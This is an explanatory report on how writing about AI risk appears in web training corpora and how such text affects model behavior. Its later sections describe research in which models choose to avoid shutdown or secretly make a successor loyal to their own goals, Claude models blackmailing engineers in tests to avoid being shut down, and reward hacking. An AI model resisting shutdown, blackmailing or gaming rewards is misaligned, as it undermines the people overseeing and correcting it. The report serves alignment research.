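X is largely closed to outsiders who build training sets. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, note that Common Crawl misses pages behind logins, inside apps and on sites that block crawlers. This excludes many major social media platforms.

X's 2026 terms also ban scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without written consent, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. Since November 2024, the terms have set damages of $15,000 for anyone who breaks them to access more than a million posts within 24 hours, according to the Knight Institute (2024), which defends free speech. A collection of 400,000 posts is too small to trigger those damages, but the scraping ban still applies.

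X has kept much wider rights for itself. According to ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, a summary of the terms that took effect on October 9, 2026, users give X a free license to use everything they post, including for training AI. Elon Musk controls both X and the AI business he founded as xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. E/acc posts may therefore be largely absent from open corpora but present in Grok's training data.

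The license permits this use but doesn't specify how many posts go into training or how often each one is used. Other developers may also have some of the posts. Data Phoenix's *The social media platform X may be looking to license its content* raised the possibility that X would sell content to outside AI companies. Posts were also easier to download from Twitter before 2023, and e/acc's founders were already posting by then.

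LessWrong is much easier to collect. Anyone can read its essays without an account, and most are far longer than the 50-word minimum. Some other discussion sites have also been open. The first version of Dolma, for example, included all the Reddit posts and comments from June 2005 to March 2023 that its builders could get from a public archive.

A crawler can collect a free Substack essay unless the site blocks crawlers, but it can't read one reserved for paying subscribers. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) notes that sites with paywalls are probably underrepresented in Common Crawl. Free outlets would then make up a larger share of the news in a corpus than of all news. Leaving out the elite American papers, which were relatively critical in the news counts, could make the news in a corpus friendlier to AI, although the Journal, which was more favorable,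 also has a paywall.

### Posts compared with essays

Essays would have an advantage even if a developer could collect everything, because they are longer. Suppose a corpus contains 400,000 posts from X, the number in the map of five clusters, and 43,000 forum essays. The first row of the table assumes 35 tokens per post, and the last assumes 2,000 tokens per essay. The middle row instead uses the post length that Anthis and colleagues measured, which was 24 words, or about 32 tokens.

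| Text | Number | Tokens each | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts, assumed length | 400,000 | 35 | 14.0 million |
| Posts, measured length | 400,000 | 32 | 12.8 million |
| Essays, assumed length | 43,000 | 2,000 | 86.0 million |

There are about nine times as many posts as essays, but the essays contain at least six times as much text. The measured post length comes from verified accounts up to April 2023, so posts may be longer now. The essay length is an assumption, but at the measured post length, the posts would contain more text only if the essays averaged under 300 tokens, or about 220 words.

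The contents of the two collections are less certain. Forum members write about many subjects besides AI. If a fifth of the essays were about AI, they would contain about 17 million tokens, not many more than the posts. But only some of the posts were accelerationist. If a fifth of them were, the accelerationist posts would contain 2.6 million tokens, and the AI essays would again contain more than six times as many. That figure still counts all the AI essays on the forum, including any that dispute the danger.

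The filters widen the gap because the 50-word rule would exclude most of these posts if each were a separate page, while a highly rated essay could appear several times.

The example compares posts with essays, so it can't show the balance between accelerationists and pessimists. Andreessen's manifesto is as long as many essays and is on an open website. Essays by technology executives and speeches by officials can pass the same filters. Open corpora are likely to miss the daily argument on X, which made up much of e/acc's output and also includes pessimists and skeptics.

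### Pages written by machines

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24 percent of pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was near zero before 2022 and has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. They analyzed 5.1 million pages, each with at least 500 characters of main text, from 71 snapshots going back to January 2019.

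Programs that detect AI text miss some of it and wrongly flag some human writing. A simple correction uses the share of pages the detector flags (*f*), the share of AI pages it catches (*s*) and the share of human pages it wrongly flags (*e*):

*True share* = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*)

Visokay and colleagues' main detector caught about 72.5 percent of fully AI-generated English text in tests on other datasets. It also flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022, when almost none could have been AI-written. If it flagged 27 percent of English-only pages today, the true share of AI-generated pages would be (0.27 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or about 33 percent. Their full model's correction also accounts for differences in language, length, type of site and how well other sites link to it, and the model uses a second detector on English pages.

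Pew got much lower figures from English-language pages in Common Crawl. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) gives Pew's overall result for July 2026, and Pew Research Center breaks the 2026 pages down by domain.

| Pages | Visokay and colleagues | Pew Research Center |
|---|---|---|
| All languages | 24% | Not measured |
| English | 32.8% | About 10% |
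| .com | 29.5% | About 10% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | About 1% |
| .gov | 5.8% | About 1% |

Both teams used an open detector from the company Pangram, but Pew reported the share of pages flagged without correcting for the detector's errors. The missing correction probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If Pew's version also caught 72.5 percent of AI text, 10 percent flagged would mean a true share of at most 14 percent. Pew set its threshold to match Pangram's commercial detector, and it doesn't mention the 500-character minimum that Visokay and colleagues used. These differences may explain some of the rest. Both studies found that AI text is several times as common on commercial sites as on educational and government ones.

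Newer pages are more likely to have been written at least partly by AI. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled pages from the Internet Archive for *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* and found that AI had written or helped write about 35 percent of newly published websites by mid-2025. Pew found the same percentage among the pages in its July 2026 sample that were dated after ChatGPT's release.

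DCLM ends too early to contain much of this text. Projected backward, Visokay and colleagues' growth rates imply that about 16 percent of English-only pages contained AI text in January 2025, just after the cutoff for Olmo 3. The share in Olmo 3's corpus before filtering should be well below that, because many of the corpus's 104 snapshots predate ChatGPT. A corpus that relies heavily on 2026 snapshots would contain far more.

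The usual filters weren't designed to catch machine-written pages. Their text tends to come in complete sentences, which helps it pass the rules on punctuation and line length. Such pages are most common on sites that few important sites link to, where they make up 27.5 percent of pages, compared with 11.6 percent on the best-connected sites.

When Li and colleagues kept only the top 20 percent of pages by PageRank, a measure based on links, their model's score fell from 27.5 to 26.1. Removing duplicates may not help much either, because the usual methods look for shared wording, while Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages were more alike in meaning than other pages.

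Some indirect evidence suggests that these pages tend to be promotional. They are most common on .com sites, and Dolezal and colleagues gave them an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other pages. But the scores cover pages on every subject, so a positive hotel description counts as much as praise for a chatbot.

*IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined ideas rather than tone, using a program that judges whether a document's ideas came from AI. The program rated ideas as more typical of AI when they went beyond the evidence, and as more human when they included downsides and open problems. The AI-typical pattern fits marketing better than warnings or criticism. The proportion of AI documents in the sample isn't an estimate for the web, because the researchers selected long documents in eight formats and discarded those that mixed human and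 AI writing.

None of these studies looked separately at machine-written pages about AI. If most such pages advertise products, they express none of the three positions and so reduce the share of all three. Some opinion writing is machine-written too. In August 2026, Pangram's detector flagged a Wall Street Journal column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated, and he replied, "Of course I used AI". A count of stance should still include a column like that, since it argues for something regardless of who or what wrote it.

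### What closed developers don't disclose

All of this applies to corpora whose builders published their methods. Penedo and colleagues write that developers often treat such choices as "closely guarded trade secrets". Li and colleagues found that even companies that release their models, such as Meta and Mistral, describe the training data only in broad terms, if at all. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, so they don't depend on Common Crawl's selection of pages. Outsiders generally can't tell which posts, paywalled articles or video transcripts such companies have bought or collected, how often each one is used in training, or how much machine-written text the companies remove.

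An undisclosed selection rule could matter a lot, judging from an older example. For GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI used only pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. This rule could admit an alarming article that Reddit users liked, but it excluded product pages that nobody shared. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered Common Crawl with a classifier trained partly on the pages selected for GPT-2. If leading developers still select pages by popularity, viral warnings about AI may have an advantage in their training data that they don't have in DCLM.

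## Counts inside open training corpora

Anyone with enough storage can download an open corpus and count what is in it, but nobody seems to have published a count of pessimistic, skeptical and accelerationist text in one. The closest measurement comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether training on writing about AI affects how a model behaves. The experiment required a version of the training data without most of that writing. The filter used to remove it flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data and 7.88 percent of the data for midtraining, a shorter, later stage that uses higher-quality text.

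The 9.30 percent doesn't cover the debate since 2023, because all of the pretraining data came from DCLM, the corpus by Li and colleagues that ends in 2022. Even a perfect count of the three positions in DCLM would miss the later period, when most people joined the debate.

### How the blocklist works

Tice and colleagues wrote their blocklist of 685 terms in nine categories by hand. Terms from four of the categories flag a document on their own, and terms from the other five flag it only in combination.

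| Category | Terms | Examples | What flags a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, RLHF, transformer | Any one term |
| Fictional AI characters | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet, GLaDOS | Any one term |
| AI safety organizations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | Any one term |
| AI companies | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind | Any one term |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | AI, robot, autonomous system | An entity plus a term from one of the four categories below |
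| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates, deceives | Only with an entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, misaligned, evil | Only with an entity |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | Only with an entity |
| Existential-risk terms | 33 | existential risk, extinction | Only with an entity |

The program searches the whole document, so the two terms in a combination can be far apart. It would flag a school newsletter that reports on a robot competition and, three items later, on a dangerous road crossing. Combinations like this were the most common reason for flagging a document, ahead of general AI terms.

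The single keywords that triggered the filter most often included "Machine Learning", "Neural Networks" and "Transformers". A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models, but the word also refers to electrical equipment and toy robots, so the filter could count an article about a power cut as writing about AI.

Tice and colleagues knew the list was crude. They preferred recall to precision because any AI text they missed would weaken their experiment, while losing some harmless documents would matter little. They aimed to catch all 230 example documents about misalignment (AI systems acting against people's wishes) while flagging less than 10 percent of the training data, and the list flagged 9.30 percent. A 5 percent limit would have required a narrower list and produced a lower figure for the same corpus.

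A similar filter for a different subject gives an idea of how much a list like this can over-flag. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a blocklist of biology terms to help remove text that might help someone make a biological weapon. The blocklist flagged 8.42 percent of the documents in the paper's sample of DCLM, far more than could plausibly be about biological weapons. For the later training stage, a classifier also reviewed the flagged documents and cleared almost half of them, reducing the flagged share from 9.36 to 4.96 percent.

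The 9.30 percent is best read as a rough upper limit on how much of DCLM is about AI, because the list misses some favorable writing. It would flag a page saying that AI will kill farmers, but not one that said only "AI will help farmers grow more food," which contains an entity but no negative term. The flagged documents therefore lean toward alarm by design, so their number can't be used to compare alarm with enthusiasm.

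### What the flagged documents argue

Tice and colleagues print three flagged documents from the midtraining data, chosen with the help of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. One is a neutral news report on a public meeting about military AI at Carnegie Mellon University. It opens with a photo caption about a robot that finds land mines and later mentions a suggestion that AI could help minimize civilian casualties. The robot makes soldiers safer, but a program that looks for machines near words about danger can't detect that.

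Another document is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a free course on professional networking. Tice and colleagues describe it as referring to "genocidal conflict" between humans and AIs. But in the passage they print, the guest is talking about what would happen if another human-like species were as intelligent as people. The document ends with a practice question about the course's name.

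The last is an opinion piece that praises AI for diagnosing cancer, calls badly applied AI "dangerous snake oil" and lists six kinds that ethical developers should avoid. It is skeptical by the definition used here. None of the three printed texts argues that AI may kill or disempower humanity, the kind of writing the filter was designed to catch. Three examples are too few to estimate a share, but they show that a flag does not reliably indicate a text's stance.

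The labeled documents used to test the blocklist can't provide a share either. Of the 529 documents, 230 (43 percent) were about misalignment, but that percentage reflects how Tice and colleagues built the test set. They chose the documents mainly from LessWrong, DCLM pages that contained science-fiction terms, and a collection of AI safety literature. They also put AI misalignment in the same group as stories about other intelligent beings in conflict with humans.

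They do call natural examples of well-behaved AI "rare". That impression comes from people who had read a lot of this material, and it fits the complaint that the web mostly describes AI as dangerous. But they searched places where dangerous AI is a popular subject. They also classified how AI behaves in a text, not what the text argues. An accelerationist essay about economic growth might never describe an AI system making a choice, so it would count as neither aligned nor misaligned.

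### The date of a crawl and the date of a text

The midtraining data is partly newer than DCLM. It consisted of 25 billion tokens from DCLM, 24 billion from ClimbMix and 1 billion from multiple-choice questions. In *CLIMB*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025) made ClimbMix from two older collections. One of these, described in *Nemotron-CC* (2024), draws on 99 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to July 2024. Some text from 2023 and the first half of 2024 could therefore be among the 7.88 percent.

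The drop from 9.30 to 7.88 percent does not show that writing about AI became less common. Diao and colleagues chose their mixture much as the Olmo 3 developers did, by testing small models, and they used reasoning questions for the tests. The share of AI text in ClimbMix depends on what helps a model answer those questions, so it is weak evidence of what people were publishing.

A late crawl date also doesn't mean the writing is recent. Common Crawl saves whatever is online, including old pages and outdated copies of newer ones. *Dated Data* (2024) used Wikipedia to measure this, because every version of a Wikipedia article has a date. A crawl from 2023 contained versions going back to 2016. In RedPajama, another open corpus, more than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, even though its builders had also added a direct copy of Wikipedia.

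The end date of a corpus doesn't show how old most of its text is. A count in FineWeb or the Olmo 3 corpus would mix arguments from 2024 with essays from 2010. To count only the recent debate, a researcher would have to date each document separately, using a publication date in the text or the first snapshot in which its address appears. Both methods can give wrong dates, since sites sometimes change old pages or move them to new addresses.

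### Counting phrases

Searching for a phrase is the easiest way to look inside a corpus. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe an index that makes this fast even in trillions of tokens. Their program lists every position in the text and sorts the positions by what comes next. For the six-word text "build AI fast or build nothing", the sorted list starts like this:

1. AI fast or build nothing
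2. build AI fast or build nothing
3. build nothing

Both entries that begin with "build" are next to each other, so the program can count the word by finding only the first and last of them. This takes a few steps even in a very long list. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Liu and colleagues offer free searches of four open corpora, including Dolma and an older one called the Pile.

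In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) used this index to find out where chatbots get their statements about themselves. She reports how often a few phrases occur per billion tokens of pretraining text.

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma v1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| as an AI, I | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| I am an AI | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.36 | 2.94 |
| I don't have access | 72.2 | 99.8 |
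| I don't have time | 225.9 | 366.4 |

The phrase "As an AI language model", which chatbots often use to introduce a refusal or a disclaimer, never occurs in the Pile, a 2020 corpus of 383 billion tokens. Dolma has about 730 examples in 2.6 trillion tokens. Šekrst also searched for phrases that report what a machine said, such as "the chatbot said" and "the AI responded". She found 138 in the Pile and 1,415 in Dolma. Because Dolma is almost seven times as large, the rate rose only from 0.36 to 0.54 per billion tokens.

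These counts are reliable because Šekrst asked a narrow question and the phrases are long and distinctive, but she still had to search separately for capital and lowercase forms and for straight and curly apostrophes. The counts show that certain words became more common, not what the writers thought, since "I am an AI" could come from a novel, a chat log or a column making fun of chatbots.

Counting the camps' own vocabulary would be much less reliable. For example, if "existential risk" appeared 50 times as often as "e/acc" in a corpus, nearly every step in inferring that pessimism outweighs accelerationism by 50 to 1 would be wrong.

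Pessimists, skeptics and accelerationists all use the phrase "existential risk", so it doesn't show which view a text takes. The phrase also appears in articles about asteroids, climate change and companies in financial trouble, and a text can predict that AI will kill everyone without using it.

A search for "e/acc" has the opposite problem, since it misses accelerationists who don't use the label. It might also return text that isn't about the movement. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an index that searches raw characters instead of tokens, where "e/acc" also matches the middle of "profile/account".

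Skeptics have no phrase comparable to "existential risk", and their complaints vary so much that any single search term would miss most of them. Counting phrases also gives more weight to writers who repeat themselves. One long essay that contains "existential risk" 40 times counts as much as 40 news stories that each contain it once.

A longer list of keywords would be of limited help. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well keywords found posts in subreddits that exist to argue about AI. The keywords matched fewer than a third of the posts that the researchers had sampled by hand. People who post in a forum for complaints about AI art don't need to mention AI, and may just write "look at the hands". Keyword lists can therefore miss posts that argue about AI, as well as flag unrelated posts about power cuts.

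Phrase counts are more useful for following one expression over time. Xu and colleagues' index covers a filtered version of DCLM and three crawls from January to March 2025, so it can be used to compare text from before and after the period when the debate grew. But the 2025 crawls are unfiltered, and DCLM's quality filter kept only a small part of the original text. A phrase could be more common in 2025 because more people were using it or because the filter removed many earlier examples.

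### Reddit communities sorted by side

No study from 2026 appears to have labeled a training corpus by stance toward AI. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but they sorted Reddit communities. They collected every post in 25 subreddits from ChatGPT's release to June 15, 2026, and decided which side each community was on by reading its name, its description and 20 random posts. Adding up their figures for each subreddit gives these totals.

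| Type of community | Communities | Posts | Posts left after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-AI | 15 | 114,309 | 41,447 |
| Pro-AI | 4 | 35,034 | 14,433 |
| Mixed | 2 | 16,702 | 8,896 |
| General | 4 | 765,595 | 270,871 |

Anti-AI communities produced 3.3 times as many posts as pro-AI ones. The ratio falls to 2.9 when deleted posts and those with fewer than five words of text below the title are excluded. Some of the lead may arise because opponents of AI have reason to set up their own forums, while enthusiasts can post in r/ChatGPT, which has more posts than all 21 of the anti-AI, pro-AI and mixed communities combined.

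The two sides also don't match the three positions. Judging by their names, most of the anti-AI communities are about AI art, low-quality AI content or dislike of AI's fans, which are skeptical themes. Only r/AIDangers has a name that suggests pessimism, and it accounts for 3 percent of the anti-AI posts. On the other side, 91 percent of the posts come from r/DefendingAIArt. Someone who defends making pictures with AI may have no opinion on how fast companies should build more powerful systems. Each community also gets a single label, so a post in an anti-AI community counts as anti-AI even if its author wrote it to argue with the members.

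Some opponents of AI run tools that trap crawlers in endless generated pages or feed them text and code with deliberate errors. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb. That is far too little to affect the balance between pessimistic, skeptical and accelerationist writing, and the pages don't argue for anything. But searching by source could work for those positions too. A researcher could add up the tokens from LessWrong, DAIR and Andreessen Horowitz in a corpus without relying on vocabulary, although this would miss every writer whose site wasn't on the list.

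### How a count of stance could work

A better count would begin with a random sample from a corpus that runs well past 2023. A classifier would label each document as arguing or not arguing each of the three positions, so a mixed text could count for more than one. Researchers would report the results in tokens as well as documents.

Because the three positions are rare, false alarms could still overwhelm the result, but researchers can correct for the classifier's mistakes if they know two numbers. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of irrelevant documents that the classifier correctly leaves alone. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flagged share is the sum of the correct catches and the false alarms:

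*Flagged share* = *sensitivity* × *true share* + (1 − *specificity*) × (1 − *true share*)

Solving this for the true share gives a correction that dates from 1978:

*True share* = (*flagged share* + *specificity* − 1) / (*sensitivity* + *specificity* − 1)

This is the same correction that Visokay and colleagues' estimate of machine-written pages relies on, written with specificity instead of the false-alarm rate.

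Suppose that 0.3 percent of a million documents are pessimistic, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. It correctly flags 2,700 of the 3,000 pessimistic documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 997,000, which is 9,970. In total it flags 12,670 documents, or 1.27 percent, and about 79 percent of those are false positives. The raw figure is therefore about four times the true share. The correction recovers the true share, since (0.01267 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) is 0.003.

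The errors also hide differences between the positions. In this invented example, the classifier is equally accurate for all three.

| Position | True share | Flagged share | Part of the true total | Part of the flagged total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 0.6% | 1.53% | 60% | 39% |
| Pessimistic | 0.3% | 1.27% | 30% | 33% |
| Accelerationist | 0.1% | 1.09% | 10% | 28% |

There is six times as much skeptical text as accelerationist text, but the raw count shows only 1.4 times as much, so a report that relied on it could wrongly describe the two as roughly balanced. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that raw shares are too high for rare categories and too low for common ones. With these error rates, the switch from too high to too low comes at a true share of 9.1 percent, and all three positions are probably far below that in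 any general corpus.

The correction is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from hand-labeled documents. If people label 1,000 documents that aren't pessimistic and the classifier gets 99 percent of them right, Lee and colleagues' uncertainty formula gives a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.35 percentage points, which is more than the 0.3 percent being measured. Reducing it to 0.05 points would take roughly 50,000 labeled documents, or about 1,700 hours of reading at two minutes each.

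The correction can fail when the test set is small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a different task, judging whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. The classifier got 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs right, a specificity of 0.968. At that specificity, the correction gives a negative answer whenever the classifier flags less than 3.2 percent of pairs as similar, and the researchers replaced negative answers with zero. One more mistake among the 94 pairs would have raised that threshold to 4.3 percent. With so few test examples, a corrected count of a rare opinion could come out as zero even if some of the writing expressed it.

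Real classifiers of opinion about AI may also be much less accurate than the one in the example. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tested a language model on 150 Reddit posts about chatbots, which people had labeled positive, neutral or negative toward the chatbot. The model correctly identified 40 of the 42 negative posts but wrongly labeled 11 others negative, a specificity of 0.90. It correctly identified 22 of the 26 positive posts and wrongly labeled 12 others positive. The test may have been harder than a random sample, because it used equal numbers of posts that an earlier version of the classifier had labeled positive, neutral and negative. A general corpus would also contain millions of texts, such as recipes and football reports, that no competent classifier would mistake for an argument about AI.

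This suggests using a blocklist to remove irrelevant documents such as recipes, which it does well. If a broad filter kept 9.3 percent of the documents, including all the pessimistic ones, pessimistic text would make up 3.2 percent of what remained. The classifier from the first example would be wrong about 25 percent of the documents it flagged, instead of 79 percent. With 1,000 labeled negatives from that smaller group, the standard error of the estimate for the whole corpus would be about 0.03 percentage points. Specificity would probably be lower because the filter would have removed the easy cases, but even at 0.90 the standard error would be about 0.11 points, less than a third of the original figure.

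The filter would need changes first, because the list Tice and colleagues used misses pages that praise AI without using a negative word. Some accelerationist text would therefore never reach the classifier. The researchers would also have to read a sample of the documents the filter rejected. If only 1 in 2,000 of those were pessimistic, the count would be too low by about 0.05 percentage points, a sixth of the total in the example.

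Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the hand-labeled documents contain the three positions in different proportions from the corpus, so researchers can search for pessimistic texts instead of reading thousands of pages to find a few. But the examples have to be as hard to classify as the texts in the corpus. A LessWrong essay on misalignment is easier to recognize than a local newspaper column with one paragraph of concern about extinction, so a test set made mostly of LessWrong essays like this would make the classifier look more sensitive than it is.

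Accuracy can also differ between the groups being compared. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), using one set of error rates for several groups can introduce a systematic bias. In the Reddit test, the raw count was 21 percent too high for negative posts and 31 percent too high for positive ones. A count of the three positions would therefore need separate error rates for each position, and preferably for forum essays, news stories and company websites too.

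## What the balance does to a trained model

The mix of writing about AI in a corpus matters to developers only if it changes how the finished model behaves. Tice and colleagues came closest to testing this, in the experiment for which they wrote their blocklist. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more tokens in a midtraining stage. The first model got ordinary data. For the second, the researchers replaced the documents that the blocklist flagged with repeats of other documents. The other two got the ordinary data plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. One of these models got documents in which AI systems act against people's wishes in high-stakes situations, and the other got documents in which AI systems behave well despite the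 same temptations.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, was always one that would help an AI with almost any goal. In one question, a model designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. An Anthropic model wrote 2,671 questions from articles, blog posts and podcasts about AI risk, and 1,503 from a textbook. The added documents covered the situations in the first set, with roughly 2,800 documents for each, but none of the situations in the textbook questions.

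The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. "Base" means before training as a chatbot. "Final" means after that training, with an instruction to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The table also includes extra versions in which the new documents came only late in training.

| Text about AI | Articles, base | Textbook, base | Articles, final | Textbook, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
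| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
| Misaligned AI added at the very end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Aligned AI added in midtraining | 6.0 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
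| Aligned AI added at the very end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

Among the four main base models, the documents about well-behaved AI had the largest effect. They cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent on the article questions and from 40 to 6 percent on the textbook questions. Filtering cut them to 31 and 22 percent. Adding documents about misaligned AI throughout training raised misaligned choices to 51 percent on the article questions and left them at 40 percent on the textbook questions.

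Random guessing would give 50 percent, so the ordinary model's 45 percent is weak evidence that web text makes models misbehave. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score 50. The ordinary model had the strongest habit of choosing by position. Some of its 14-point gap from the filtered model may therefore reflect that habit rather than anything the filter removed. The late additions are better evidence that bad examples can do harm, since 67 and 73.5 percent are well above chance.

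All the models went through the same further training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Surprisingly, the model trained throughout on documents about misaligned AI ended at 21 percent, below the ordinary model's 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that learns about bad behavior early may be easier to train out of it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model had already become much less misaligned early in midtraining, while its training data still included those documents at the same rate. The researchers found no obvious error in their setup that would account for it.

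When the misaligned documents came only late in training, the final models stayed above the ordinary model, at 42 to 43 percent. They had seen about 0.5 billion tokens of such text, while the model that ended at 21 percent had seen 5.5 billion. Ranking these models by the amount of alarming text in their training data would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

The researchers trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance. They also point out that their models are small, that picking one of two options is far simpler than acting in the world, and that they left out the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that leading companies use. Their safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users rather than AI systems seeking power.

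Their own comparison with other open models suggests that the last two limits matter. Olmo 3, which is about the same size as the experimental models, made misaligned choices on 13 percent of the article questions when given the same instruction, and its predecessor did so on 8 percent. Olmo 3's training data is also newer and contains more of the AI debate than the experiment's data. These models differ from the experimental ones in many ways, but they show that a model can learn from a lot of ordinary web text and still do well on this test.

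### Depictions of AI and opinions about it

The added documents varied in how they portrayed AI systems' behavior but not in the opinions they included about what governments or companies should do about AI, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of pessimistic, skeptical or accelerationist essays.

The two overlap most in pessimistic writing. An essay on why superintelligence would kill everyone may include a scenario in which an AI deceives its makers, much like the misaligned documents. But an essay that calls for a treaty on computer chips may never mention an AI system making a choice. Skeptical articles mostly describe choices by people, such as an employer buying unreliable hiring software, and accelerationist ones tend to discuss growth, competition and regulators. If depictions are what change a model, pessimistic text is the most likely of the three to have an effect,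 but a science-fiction novel by someone with no opinion on AI policy could have the same effect.

The comparison with the filtered model doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism either. The blocklist removed about 46.5 billion tokens, far from all of them pessimistic, and any of that text could have contributed to the 14-point difference. The pretraining text also predates most of the recent debate.

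A direct test would be affordable. A full training run cost Tice and colleagues about $35,000, and the versions with documents added at the end needed only one billion extra tokens, half of them new. Researchers could train four copies of one base model a little further. Three copies would each get essays from a different position, and the fourth would get essays on an unrelated subject. The researchers would remove any descriptions of AI systems making choices from the essays before training, then give all four copies the two-choice test and a set of questions about AI policy. The essays might change the policy answers without affecting the choices.

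### Adding good examples or removing bad ones

The model with aligned documents added throughout was also trained on all the ordinary web text about dangerous AI, and still reached 9 percent. Filtering that text out as well brought the base model down to 4 percent. After further training, the filtered version was slightly better with the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless (7 against 9 percent) and slightly worse without it (16 against 13 percent). Tice and colleagues conclude that developers should add good examples and don't need to filter.

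This supports the view that the presence of good examples matters more than the volume of bad ones, but it doesn't show that the balance is irrelevant. The five billion tokens of aligned documents in pretraining may have outweighed everything comparable in the corpus, since one percent of a corpus could easily be most of its text on a narrow subject. If a tenth of the flagged text described AI systems making choices, that would be 4.65 billion tokens, and much of it would be less relevant to the test.

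The effect also depends on how closely the added text resembles the test. A reader of an early draft suspected that much of the effect arose because the documents resembled the questions. The textbook results count against the simplest version of that objection, but the textbook covers many of the same dangers. When the researchers instead used 881 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, the results were much worse than with the targeted documents. The researchers suggest this may be because novels are mostly plot and scenery, or because small models can't apply a lesson from a novel to a question about shutdown.

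Stories did help larger models at Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. Training on only 14 million tokens of invented stories about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned behavior, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

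Kutasov and colleagues think the models fell back on expectations from pretraining, most likely from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The full write-up also cites a gap in the company's safety training. That training consisted almost entirely of chat, while the test let the model act through software tools. The researchers didn't train a model without science fiction, so its role is an inference. They also don't single out essays by pessimists.

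Their other results suggest that the content of examples can matter more than their number. Training on about 30 million tokens of transcripts in which the assistant refused to misbehave lowered the misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 percent. Similar transcripts that also explained the ethical reasons for refusing lowered it to about 3 percent. Three million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas did as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test.

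A proposal from September 2026 calls for developers to do both, removing a large amount of AI-safety writing, general discussion of AI and stories about hostile AI from pretraining data, and adding millions of documents in which AI systems help and protect people. Its author accepts that people will go on writing about AI risk and wants developers to change the data instead, arguing that the change is cheap and that even a small reduction in the risk of disaster is worth having.

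Critics of filtering argue that a model trained on little writing about AI risk would be bad at advising legislators and assisting safety researchers. Removing general discussion of AI would also remove most skeptical and accelerationist writing, so the model would learn less about the whole debate.

Another objection is that filtering could cause problems in later training. Models sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. A model that has never read about reward hacking may be less likely to try it at first. But if it does so by chance and gets rewarded, it may draw worse lessons from the reward because it hasn't read why people object. A personality test gives this worry some support. The filtered base model scored higher than the ordinary one on traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, closer to what random answers would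 give. Tice and colleagues think it had a poor idea of how an AI system should behave.

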